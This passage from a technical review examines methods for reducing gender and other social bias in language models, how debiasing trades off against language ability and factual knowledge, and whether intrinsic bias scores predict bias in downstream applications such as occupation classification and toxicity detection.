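| Race (trained) | 58.1 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 41.7 |
| Religion | 71.4 | 43.8 | 65.2 | 62.6 |
| Nationality | 62.9 | 64.2 | 62.5 | 37.9 |
| Age | 55.2 | 63.2 | 53.3 | 52.2 |
| Disability | 61.7 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 77.3 |

Lan and colleagues interpret the shifts as evidence that correcting prominent biases partly generalises to others. BERT's score for religion supports this, but its score for age got worse by eight points, and CamemBERT's score for disability got worse by fifteen. Some of this is due to chance, since a score based on 100 sentence pairs has a standard error of five points. CamemBERT's overall score improved from 57.4 to 50.7, partly because categories that scored below 50 offset those that scored above it.

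An overall score can hide harm in another way. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters on questions about gender, using a preference loss, which raises the probability of a better answer relative to a worse one. One question in their test is which of two preschool teachers is good at the job. The text contains the answer for half the questions, and for the other half the only correct response is that nobody can tell.

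Overall accuracy rose for every attribute Paraschou and colleagues tested, including race, age and disability. On the questions without enough information to answer, however, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and Llama 3.1 also got worse on sexual orientation and disability. These questions reveal stereotypes most directly, because a model that names one of the two people has no other basis for the choice. The overall rise may be partly due to the training questions coming from the same benchmark.

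### Languages with grammatical gender

In English, changing one word makes "he works as a doctor" a sentence about a woman, but in Maltese the verb changes from *jaħdem* to *taħdem* and the noun from *tabib* to *tabiba*. This makes the losses harder to apply, because Maltese often has no neutral word for an occupation to use as a target. A penalty that pulled *tabiba* equally close to "he" and "she" would remove grammatical information along with the stereotype. The ratio penalty has the same problem, because it would push "he" and "she" to be equally likely before *jaħdem*, where only "he" is grammatical.

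Grammatical gender also interferes with measuring bias. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, built 5,400 sentences each in English and German, such as "My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work". They chose 60 occupations from American labour statistics: 20 held mostly by women, 20 mostly by men and 20 by both about equally. Their score is

log [ P(person word | occupation visible) / P(person word | occupation masked) ]

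A positive score means that seeing the occupation makes the person word, here "mother", more likely.

| Occupations | English, female words | English, male words | German, female words | German, male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

The English scores follow the stereotypes, but the German ones are nearly the same for all three kinds of occupation. A score of 2.1 means that seeing the occupation made a female word about eight times as likely, whether the job was nursing or firefighting. This happens because German grammar marks the person's gender in the occupation word, as in *Feuerwehrfrau*, which means a female firefighter. This effect hides any stereotype in German BERT.

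Bartl and colleagues then fine-tuned English BERT on gender-swapped text with the ordinary masked-word loss. The score for female words with mostly male occupations rose from −0.83 to 0.13. They report no German results after fine-tuning because the bias measure did not work in German, so their study leaves open whether the debiasing would transfer.

Galea and Borg tested debiasing on two Maltese encoders. BERTu was trained only on Maltese, while mBERTu is a multilingual BERT trained further on Maltese. They translated the SEAT sentences and used an existing Maltese version of CrowS-Pairs. They tried GuiDebias, which treats stereotyped and other sentences differently, with two sets of training data, one that they checked by hand and one from machine translation.

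| Method | BERTu, CrowS-Pairs | BERTu, SEAT | mBERTu, CrowS-Pairs | mBERTu, SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.40 | 0.530 | 51.20 | 0.540 |
| Gender-swapped text | 49.19 | 0.460 | 48.83 | 0.462 |
| More dropout | 53.92 | 0.737 | 50.16 | 0.345 |
| GuiDebias, checked data | 55.46 | 0.529 | 53.31 | 0.281 |
| GuiDebias, machine translation | 57.84 | 0.530 | 51.58 | 0.430 |
| Auto-Debias | 52.78 | 0.495 | 54.56 | 0.341 |

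Galea and Borg conclude that swapping words in the text worked best and that GuiDebias did not transfer well. The results for BERTu support this on both CrowS-Pairs and SEAT, but those for mBERTu depend on the measure. On CrowS-Pairs, mBERTu had almost no bias to remove, and swapping left its score about as far from 50 as before. On SEAT, GuiDebias and Auto-Debias both did better than swapping.

Swapping also produced ungrammatical Maltese. The script replaced words from a list of 193 pairs but did not change the verbs around them, and 25.5 per cent of a sample of 200 swapped sentences contained errors. Galea and Borg did not test the models on other language tasks, so nobody knows how much training on these sentences hurt performance on them.

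HEIMAT's French version avoids agreement errors in its training text by having a language model write prompts that respect agreement. But its loss still compares the model's whole next-word distribution across groups. French adjectives agree with their nouns, so the loss penalises the model for correctly preferring *seule* to *seul* after a phrase about a woman. CamemBERT's average score on three French benchmarks hardly changed, from 89.05 to 89.18, but these are text classification tasks, which might not reveal agreement errors. One remedy would be to add up the probabilities of each word's masculine and feminine forms before comparing the groups.

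## What does debiasing cost in language ability?

A debiasing loss can weaken a model's general language ability, such as its grammar and its prediction of ordinary words. It can also remove facts about groups that the model should keep, such as that a king is a man or that the military draft in the United States has applied only to men. The usual tests of language ability mostly measure the first kind of damage.

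### Catastrophic forgetting

When a network trains on new material, it often loses abilities it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Debiasing is prone to this because all of a model's predictions share the same parameters, and the training text is often small and narrow. CCPA used 10,510 sentences, and Kaneko and Bollegala used about 88,000. The loss doesn't include predictions that never come up in that text, so it can't prevent a training step from making them worse.

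Debiasing can remove grammar along with a stereotype, as happens in a model with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, that both start at 1. The model's preference for "his" over "her" after "doctor" is w₁ + w₂, and its preference for "are" over "is" after a plural noun is w₁. Training on the penalty (w₁ + w₂)² lowers both parameters equally until they reach 0, which removes both preferences. Setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 would also reduce the penalty to 0, but would keep the grammar. Training favours this second solution only if the loss includes a preservation term.

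### What each preservation term leaves exposed

Kaneko and Bollegala's term penalises the squared distance between the new hidden states and the original ones. It weights all directions equally, although some affect the model's predictions far more than others. A shift of 0.2 in one coordinate always adds 0.04 to the term. If the output layer multiplies that coordinate by 10 when it scores a word, the shift changes the word's score by 2 and its odds by a factor of 7.4. The term would also preserve the stereotype if it covered the sentences about nurses and doctors.

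Other methods compare the model's outputs with those of the original model. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) does this for programs that use models like BERT to grade generated text. Its loss includes a term that keeps each grade close to the one the unaltered program gives. BiasEdit compares word probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights each word by its original probability and so gives little weight to rare words. If a word's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the divergence is only 0.0014, even though the model is now a tenth as likely to use the word. Hidden states can also change while the predictions stay the same, which can affect applications that use the hidden states.

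The original language modelling loss does not compare the model with the earlier one. Tests of MABEL and TriCon-Fair without this loss showed that it keeps the output layer working, but it only rewards predicting the training text. A model that trains on news commentary can still get worse at other kinds of writing, and training on stereotypes in the news text pushes the model back towards them. The loss is also averaged over all words, so losing the ability to tell "he" from "she" would raise perplexity by only about 2 per cent, by the earlier calculation for Qian and colleagues' model.

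### Why one value of λ can mislead

Suppose that training moves a model a fraction x of the way from its original state to one without bias. Let the remaining bias be (1 − x)² and the lost ability x². The sum x² + λ(1 − x)² is smallest at x = λ/(1 + λ), so each λ gives one point on a curve:

| λ | x | Remaining bias | Lost ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
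| 3 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

Raising x from 0 to 0.25 removes 0.44 of the bias and lowers language ability by 0.06. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.75 removes only 0.19 of the bias and lowers language ability by 0.31.

A worse method might lose 2x² of ability, rather than x², for the same reduction in bias. If its developers report results at x = 0.25 and the better method's developers report theirs at x = 0.75, the losses are 0.13 and 0.56. The worse method then appears to do less damage, although it loses twice as much ability for any given reduction in bias. To compare the two, a researcher needs several points on each curve, or runs tuned to the same level of ability.

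Real curves are less regular. In Bordia and Bowman's experiments, bias fell at small values of λ but rose above its starting level at λ = 1. Training length also acts much like λ, as with Auto-Debias. A developer can set a limit on the acceptable loss of ability, try several values of λ and keep the strongest correction within the limit. The data used for this choice should be separate from the final bias test, but Kaneko and Bollegala did not keep them separate for their SEAT-6 scores.

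### Training a small part of the model

Another way to limit forgetting is to freeze most of the parameters. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, introduced ADELE, which adds a small network called an adapter to each layer and trains only the adapters. It uses the ordinary masked-word loss on gender-swapped text. An adapter computes

U g(D h) + r

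Here h is the layer's hidden state and r is a vector that bypasses the adapter. The matrix D compresses h, g is a simple nonlinear function, and U expands the result to full size. If D reduces BERT's 768 numbers to 48, the adapters in all twelve layers have about 0.9 million parameters in total, less than 1 per cent of the model. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues write that this bottleneck forces the model to discard irrelevant information. But r bypasses the bottleneck, so the adapter adds a correction to r without removing the information in it.

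Lauscher and colleagues report that debiasing persisted after large-scale training on other tasks when those tasks had their own adapters, and that it transferred to six other languages through multilingual BERT. *Fair and Argumentative Language Modeling for Computational Argumentation* (2022) tested debiasing adapters in BERT and GPT-2. The measured bias was no longer statistically significant, except in GPT-2 with adapters trained on Wikipedia. *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (2023) trains a separate adapter for each protected attribute and then combines them. With several attributes, this caused less forgetting than training the whole model, and task performance stayed about the same. Removing the adapters restores the original model.

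Freezing the original parameters doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour, however, because every prediction depends on the adapters while they are in place. In *DiFair*, Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023) masked gendered words in sentences and measured how often a model's top prediction was a gendered word, right or wrong. With ADELE, this rate fell from 80.0 to 76.5 per cent in BERT, but from 80.5 to 16.5 per cent in RoBERTa.

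Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022) add no parameters to the model and freeze over 99 per cent of the existing ones. They train only the numbers that rescale vectors within each layer (layer normalisation) or the vectors that mark word positions, which together make up about 0.4 per cent of BERT's parameters. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues include this kind of selective updating in *FairLangProc*, but their code example trains all the attention layers, about a quarter of BERT's parameters. Their results for selective updating, given below, may therefore not apply to Gira and colleagues' version.

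### Computing cost

Training fewer parameters saves memory. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores two extra numbers for every parameter it trains. At four bytes each, these take 56 gigabytes for a model with seven billion parameters, or about 0.6 gigabytes if only 1 per cent of the parameters are trained. Training time falls less, because each step still runs the whole network. *MAFIA* (2024) cites an estimate that adapters are about 60 per cent more efficient than full fine-tuning. Adapters also save storage, since a developer who wants separate corrections for gender, race and religion can keep three adapters instead of three models.

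The amount of training text also affects how much computation debiasing takes. According to *FairDistillation* (2022), ADELE's adapters were trained on a third of BERT's original corpus. Training with several of the losses in earlier sections took only a few hours on one graphics card. A preservation term that compares the model with an untouched copy adds computation, because the copy has to process the same sentences.

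### Do lower bias scores come with worse language modelling?

Meade and colleagues put this question to five techniques. Besides Sent-Debias and INLP, they tested gender-swapped text, increased dropout and Self-Debias, which leaves the model unchanged. Self-Debias prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, finds the words that this makes more likely, and lowers their probability in normal use. The table gives their results for gender. (For BERT, they computed perplexity by masking one word at a time, so its values are not comparable with GPT-2's.)

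| Model | Technique | SS | Perplexity | LMS | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 60.3 | 4.5 | 84.2 | 77.7 |
| BERT | Gender-swapped text | 59.6 | 4.1 | 83.1 | 77.5 |
| BERT | More dropout | 60.7 | 4.2 | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| BERT | INLP | 57.3 | 6.2 | 80.6 | 76.8 |
| BERT | Self-Debias | 59.3 | 5.5 | 84.1 | – |
| BERT | Sent-Debias | 59.4 | 4.5 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| GPT-2 | None | 62.7 | 30.2 | 91.0 | 73.0 |
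| GPT-2 | Gender-swapped text | 64.0 | 35.3 | 90.4 | 74.2 |
| GPT-2 | More dropout | 63.4 | 37.4 | 90.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-2 | INLP | 60.2 | 42.5 | 91.6 | 73.1 |
| GPT-2 | Self-Debias | 60.8 | 31.9 | 89.1 | – |
| GPT-2 | Sent-Debias | 56.1 | 65.5 | 87.4 | 72.6 |

In both models, the technique that lowered the stereotype score (SS) most also raised perplexity most. Meade and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real. They rate Self-Debias as the strongest technique overall because it improved the scores for gender, race and religion most consistently.

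Only two of the five techniques, swapped text and dropout, retrain the model, and neither adds a debiasing term to the loss. Both changed BERT's stereotype score (SS) by less than a point and raised GPT-2's. They improved BERT's perplexity, probably because the extra training used Wikipedia, which is also the source of the test text. However, the same training made GPT-2's perplexity 17 to 24 per cent worse.

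Debiasing hardly changed GLUE scores, perhaps because fine-tuning for each task lets the model relearn what it needs, as Meade and colleagues suggest. Sent-Debias doubled GPT-2's perplexity but lowered its average GLUE score by only 0.4 points.

*FairLangProc* compares methods that do change the loss. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each GLUE task with each method, then used a test related to SEAT-7 to measure how strongly it associated men with mathematics and women with the arts. Their GLUE averages include WNLI, a pronoun task with only 71 test examples, on which scores ranged from 34 to 56 per cent. The GLUE averages in the table exclude WNLI, and the table also adds the average absolute bias score.

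| Method | GLUE without WNLI | Average bias | Average size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Gender-swapped text | 82.0 | 0.127 | 0.151 |
| Penalty on distance between paired words | 78.1 | 0.117 | 0.203 |
| EAR (penalty on narrow attention) | 81.6 | 0.049 | 0.247 |
| ADELE | 81.4 | 0.121 | 0.223 |
| Selective updating | 79.0 | 0.044 | 0.086 |

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues recommend EAR, which had the highest GLUE average and one of the lowest bias scores. It leads on GLUE because of its WNLI score, and its average bias is low because a score of −0.762 after one task offsets positive scores after others. If the sign is ignored, the model was as biased after EAR as before.

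Selective updating reduced bias the most but lowered the GLUE score by 2.7 points. The score may have dropped because the model could change few of its parameters to learn a new task, rather than because of forgetting. The distance penalty lowered the sentence similarity score by 32.5 points and the score on each of the other tasks in the average by less than one point. All these figures come from single runs, and Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call the comparison a proof of concept.

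### More natural swapped sentences

Parihar and colleagues attribute part of the damage to swapped sentences that differ in style from the model's original training text. In their method, Context-CDA, a larger model (Llama 3, with eight billion parameters) rewrites each swapped sentence with more context. A filter then removes the 30 per cent of sentences with the most uncertain meaning, as measured on the model being debiased. The method estimates this uncertainty by generating several versions of a sentence, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the uncertainty over the groups.

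| Model | Training | SS | LMS | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT | Swapped text | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT | Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2 | Swapped text | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2 | Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

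Rewriting prevented most of the loss in language modeling score (LMS) and improved the stereotype score (SS) slightly more than plain swapping did. For BERT, SS still fell by only 2.2 points.

Plain swapping lowered BERT's LMS by 11.5 points here, compared with 1.1 in Meade and colleagues' study. The length of training may explain much of the difference. Parihar and colleagues trained on news commentary, and the scores settled only after 75 to 85 passes through the data, which gives the model plenty of time to forget what it learned in pre-training. Context-CDA also shifts some of the burden to preparing the data, since a large model has to rewrite the whole corpus before training starts.

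### Facts about groups

A debiased model can keep its grammar and vocabulary but lose track of a person's gender. *DiFair* measures this separately, with 984 sentences that reveal the gender of a masked word and 1,522 that do not. For each sentence, Zakizadeh and colleagues calculate the gap between the probabilities of the most likely male word and the most likely female word. The gender-specific score is the average gap in the first set, where the gap should be large. The gender-neutral score is 1 minus the average gap in the second set, where the gap should be small. The table gives both scores for BERT as percentages, with their harmonic mean.

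| Training | Gender-specific | Gender-neutral | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| Gender-swapped text | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| More dropout | 55.2 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala's loss | 59.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
| ADELE | 34.3 | 80.2 | 48.1 |
| Auto-Debias | 13.9 | 91.8 | 24.2 |

Swapped text, ADELE and Auto-Debias made BERT much more neutral in sentences that don't specify a gender, but also in sentences that do. Auto-Debias, which has no preservation term, did the most damage. Kaneko and Bollegala's loss preserved factual gender but did not make BERT more neutral. The gender-specific score may understate the damage because it measures only the size of the gap between "he" and "she", so a model that confidently predicted "he" for a woman would still score well.

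*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) presents a method, 2DAMA, designed to separate stereotypes from factual gender. It edits the weights of Llama models directly, without a training loss. It finds the directions that encode stereotypes, as in "The salesperson laughed because", and those that encode facts, as in "The king laughed because". It then erases the stereotype directions but spares any that mainly encode facts. In Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, this reduced the influence of stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she" by 51 per cent and the influence of factual gender by 36 per cent. When no directions were spared, the reductions were 60 and 51 per cent.

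Even a method designed to preserve factual gender reduced factual gender's influence by over a third. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that erasing the stereotype would leave factual gender intact under certain conditions. One is that the two signals are independent given the model's vector, which they consider unlikely in a real model. A threshold controls how much factual gender to spare and, like λ, trades removing the stereotype against preserving factual gender. In a translation model, the edit barely affected translation into English, but it lowered one quality score from 58.1 to 54.8 for translation into German, where articles and nouns mark gender.

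Legal differences between groups are harder to test with pronouns. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which require telling groups apart. One asks which item a clothing shop that bans headwear for its employees might refuse to let an interviewee wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models that ignore group differences. Two models with nearly perfect scores on such benchmarks seldom scored above 75 per cent on the new questions.

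They then added prompts telling three large models to be unbiased, and accuracy on the questions that call for a distinction fell in nearly every case. Some models switched from correctly answering that women were overrepresented in an occupation to answering that neither sex was. Because this test used prompts, it is only indirect evidence of what a training loss with the same aim might do.

A prompt cannot erase anything from a model's parameters, so the models still had the knowledge in these cases. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can generally recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether a difference was relevant before answering. This gave the highest accuracy on questions that call for a distinction in 28 of 40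 combinations of model and test. That result alone does not prove that models can recognise relevant differences, because Wang and colleagues found that prompts encouraging distinctions raised accuracy on such questions but also led models to make more unwarranted distinctions.

Unlike a prompt, training can overwrite a model's knowledge. None of these tests covers medicine, where an error could do the most harm. If its word list included diseases, a loss like Auto-Debias's would train a model to assign breast cancer the same probability in men and women.

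## Does a less biased embedding give a less biased application?

Most of the bias scores so far are intrinsic, meaning they are computed from the model alone. An application adds a classifier and its own training data, and fine-tuning usually changes the encoder as well. A lower intrinsic score may therefore not lead to fairer decisions, and it did not in most of the experiments below.

### Bias in a classifier's decisions

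A common extrinsic test is the biography task from the INLP and *LEACE* experiments, in which a classifier predicts a person's occupation from their biography. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected the biographies in 2019, about 397,000 across 28 occupations. Researchers remove the opening sentence of each one because it names the occupation. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) gives the example of a nurse whose biography mentions her experience in "weight loss surgery, patient support, education, and diabetes".

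The usual measure is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier identifies correctly. For occupation y and group g,

TPR(y, g) = P(prediction = y | occupation = y, group = g)

Suppose the classifier recognises 60 of 100 female surgeons and 78 of 100 male ones. The gap is 0.60 − 0.78 = −0.18, and a male surgeon is 1.3 times as likely to be recognised. If women make up 15 per cent of surgeons, they will make up 12 per cent of the surgeons a recruiter finds with this classifier.

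Researchers combine the gaps for different occupations in several ways. If the classifier recognises 90 per cent of female nurses and 80 per cent of male ones, the gap for nurses is +0.10. If the gap for another occupation is −0.18, the average of the two is −0.04, which looks nearly fair because the gaps partly cancel, but their average size is 0.14. A third option is the correlation between each occupation's gap and its share of women. This shows whether errors follow the stereotype, but it stays the same if every gap shrinks by half.

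In other tasks, a different error may matter more. A hate-speech detector can do harm by flagging innocent posts that mention a group or by missing abuse aimed at that group. Checking for the first harm requires comparing false positive rates.

### A missing correlation in static embeddings

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), from which SEAT derives, predicts bias in applications. They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT, but knew of no research confirming that debiasing embeddings makes applications less biased.

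They trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from its pieces. They made some versions less biased and others more biased by removing sentences from the training text or moving the finished vectors. For each version, they froze the vectors, trained an application on them and compared the application's performance gap with the vectors' WEAT score. The applications were coreference resolution in English and hate-speech detection in English and Spanish.

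No correlation held across all conditions. For coreference, WEAT correlated moderately and positively with the gap in word2vec but did not correlate with it in fastText. For English hate speech, the correlation with the gap in recall (the true positive rate) was positive when the modification moved the vectors and negative when it edited the text. Even unmodified, the two kinds of embedding gave opposite biases in precision, the share of flagged tweets that were hateful. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for those targeting women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

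*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) argued that the two measures had been testing different biases. WEAT's standard word lists compare men and women on career and family, or on mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test WinoBias covers occupations such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao therefore took WEAT's words from each application's own test data and generated 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias. The table gives the range of rank correlations for gender across both kinds of embedding and several ways of measuring the gap.

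| Words used in WEAT | Coreference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Words from the application's test | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

WEAT predicted the coreference gap well when both measures tested the same occupation words. But for this condition, Katô and Miyao had also changed which words they modified in the embeddings, deliberately varying the bias of those occupation words. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that WEAT tracks changes to the words it tests, but weaker evidence that it can rank unmodified embeddings. Even at a WEAT score of zero, coreference performance was about 10 points better on stereotypical sentences.

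Matching the words did not help with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, whereas the coreference test depends directly on how a pronoun relates to an occupation word.

### Debiased encoders after fine-tuning

Kaneko and colleagues looked for the same relationship in contextual models. They debiased each of seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT in three ways: with Kaneko and Bollegala's loss, with gender-swapped text and with more dropout. Including the originals, they had 28 models.

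The intrinsic measures were StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and AULA, which scores whole sentences without masking any words. The extrinsic measures were the TPR gap on the biographies and two others:

- The similarity test checks whether a model rates "A nurse is walking" as closer to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking".
- The inference test compares how often the model correctly answers "neutral" for sentences about men and about women.

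All three methods reduced intrinsic bias. Bias also fell on the similarity test, but it rose on the biographies and the inference test. In one standard version of BERT, Kaneko and Bollegala's loss improved all three intrinsic scores but worsened all three extrinsic ones.

The same loss had earlier improved BERT's neutral probability on inference. The two results are compatible because the newer score measures the difference between genders. A model can answer "neutral" more often overall while that difference grows. A model that made the same number of mistakes about men and women would score a perfect 0.

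Kaneko and colleagues then used Kendall's τ to calculate how well each intrinsic measure predicted each extrinsic one. This statistic is based on how often two measures rank a pair of models in the same order. It is 1 if they agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they agree on none. Each cell gives τ before and after training the models on the task data.

| Extrinsic measure | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | AULA |
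|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | −0.02 → 0.24 | −0.17 → −0.17 | −0.20 → 0.11 |
| Similarity | 0.53 → 0.38 | −0.08 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.13 |
| Inference | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.17 |

Only three of the eighteen values (0.53, 0.38 and 0.30) are statistically significant. The highest, 0.53, means the two measures agreed on about 77 per cent of pairs of models. With 28 models, chance alone produces values of around ±0.13, and the four versions of each encoder are not independent, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Even so, correlations this weak are little help to a developer choosing between two models.

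### Learning the bias again

Kaneko and colleagues suggest that debiased models relearn bias from the task data. They saved copies of one BERT and one RoBERTa model every 500 steps during fine-tuning, up to step 5,500. Extrinsic bias increased on all three tasks in both the debiased and original versions. Some debiased versions were more biased than the original even early in fine-tuning.

Bias can enter through texts that state a stereotype outright, or through the labels on harmless texts. For example, labeling "A nurse is walking" as implying "A woman is walking" teaches the model that nurses are women.

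As further evidence, Kaneko and colleagues counted gendered words in the task data. Masculine words outnumbered feminine ones by 1.6 to 1 in the similarity data, 1.7 to 1 in the biographies and 2.5 to 1 in the inference data. Bias rose in more models on the tasks with higher ratios. But those tasks also had more training examples, with about 5,700 for similarity, 251,000 for biographies and 393,000 for inference. The models may simply have lost more of their debiasing the longer they trained.

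In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested how much the starting model matters by altering it before fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa to classify the biographies, with pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Some versions started from word vectors debiased with Sent-Debias, some from vectors with added random noise, and others from random parameters with no pre-training.

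Sent-Debias reduced RoBERTa's preference for stereotypical pronouns as intended, but after fine-tuning, male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female ones to be recognised as surgeons. Even with the correction at 50 times its normal strength, the biases across occupations correlated at 0.96 with those of the uncorrected model. The network without pre-training, which could only have learned its biases from the biographies, had almost the same pattern of bias as ordinary RoBERTa (a correlation of 0.93), although its accuracy was lower (80.4 per cent against 86.3).

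To compare the two sources of bias, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression:

log(TPR_she / TPR_he) = β₀ + β₁ × (bias before fine-tuning) + β₂ × (share of "she" biographies) + controls

The first predictor is how strongly the model associates the occupation with "she" rather than "he", and the second is the share of that occupation's biographies that use "she". The table gives the estimated effects and those from a similar regression for toxicity.

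| Task | Change | Effect after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Model's pronoun bias falls by 0.3 | TPR ratio rises by 0.5% |
| Biographies | Share of "she" biographies rises by 10 points | TPR ratio rises by 6.5% |
| Toxicity | Model's negative sentiment towards a group rises by 0.1 | False positive rate rises by 3.7% |
| Toxicity | Share of the group's mentions that are toxic rises by 10 points | False positive rate rises by 6.3% |

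Debiasing lowered pronoun bias for nurses by 0.3, and one standard deviation of the sentiment score is 0.1. Task data had the larger effect in both tasks, but the starting model also mattered in toxicity detection.

### Correcting the task data

Steed and colleagues balanced the task data, which should help if that data causes most of the bias. They removed biographies until each occupation had as many with "he" as with "she", but the pattern of bias hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the original). They also removed from the toxicity data every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay". The pattern of bias remained in the pre-trained model (a correlation of 0.93) but not in the network without pre-training (0.09).

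In toxicity detection, either the task data or pre-training can be enough to bias a model. The model can learn to treat "gay" as toxic from the task data, or it can learn the association in pre-training and keep it even if the task data never uses the word, so removing one source of bias leaves the other in place.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) had more success with balancing in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They also trained RoBERTa on the biographies and cut the training data to equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women fell from 0.76 to 0.32.

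The results may differ because Steed and colleagues had already removed pronouns. Orgad and colleagues treated removing gendered words as a separate method, so balancing could stop their classifier from using "she" as evidence that someone is a nurse. Balancing may have less effect on the subtler cues that remain once pronouns are gone. The studies also use different statistics. The figure of 0.94 compares the pattern of bias across occupations, which could stay the same even if every bias shrank. But Steed and colleagues also found little change in the size of the bias for occupations such as surgeon.

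Orgad and colleagues then asked whether balancing had changed the encoder or only the classification layer on top. They froze the encoder and retrained that layer on the original, unbalanced data. They also trained a probe to predict gender from the encoder's vectors. The probe's score, called compression, measures how much the vectors shorten the description of the gender labels, so a higher score means gender is easier to extract.

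| Training data | Compression | Correlation of gap with share of women | After retraining the top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by removing examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Most of the benefit of removing examples disappeared when the top layer was retrained. The classifier had learned not to use gender in a stereotypical way, but the encoder still contained information about gender. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. The top layer can reduce bias without any change to the encoder. With the original RoBERTa, kept frozen, and balanced data, the correlation was only 0.15. A developer who deploys that classifier gets fairer decisions, but the benefit doesn't extend to other tasks that reuse the encoder.

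In this task, removing names and gendered words made gender much harder to extract from the encoder, but the classifier's errors still followed the stereotype almost as closely as before.

In coreference resolution, the encoder's bias was closely related to the application's. Orgad and colleagues trained a coreference system on both original and gender-swapped text. Its gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 6.6 points to 2.3, and rose only to 3.7 after they retrained the top layers on the original data. Across all training methods, compression accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in this gap, while CEAT, a version of WEAT for contextual embeddings, accounted for 25 per cent.

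The 82 per cent may overstate how precisely compression predicts bias. The systems trained on swapped text have low compression and small gaps, while the others have high compression and large gaps. Two well-separated groups like these can produce a high figure even if compression doesn't predict differences within each group.

### Faults in the tests

Random error in a test also weakens correlations. If a fraction R_A of the variance in one measure is real, and a fraction R_B in the other, then

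observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_A × R_B)

If half of the variance in each measure is noise, even a perfect relationship shows up as a correlation of 0.5. Small test sets and badly written test items both add noise.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined four benchmarks made of contrasting sentences, including StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias. It found that the benchmarks often left unclear what they measured, and that many items relied on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. The CrowS-Pairs item that replaces "mentally ill people" with "White people" has this kind of problem, because the groups overlap and a model's preference between the two sentences therefore does not reveal a clear bias.

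Translation can add errors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that the Spanish version of WEAT kept names such as Amy, which is uncommon in Spanish and sounds upper-class. Nearly all its nouns for science and art were also grammatically feminine, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. The researchers had to rewrite the word lists before using them.

Extrinsic tests also have faults. Steed and colleagues point out that the people who label comments as toxic may be prejudiced, which would distort any error rate computed from their labels. An extrinsic score also covers only one task, and Kaneko and colleagues got conflicting results from three extrinsic tests on whether debiasing had helped.

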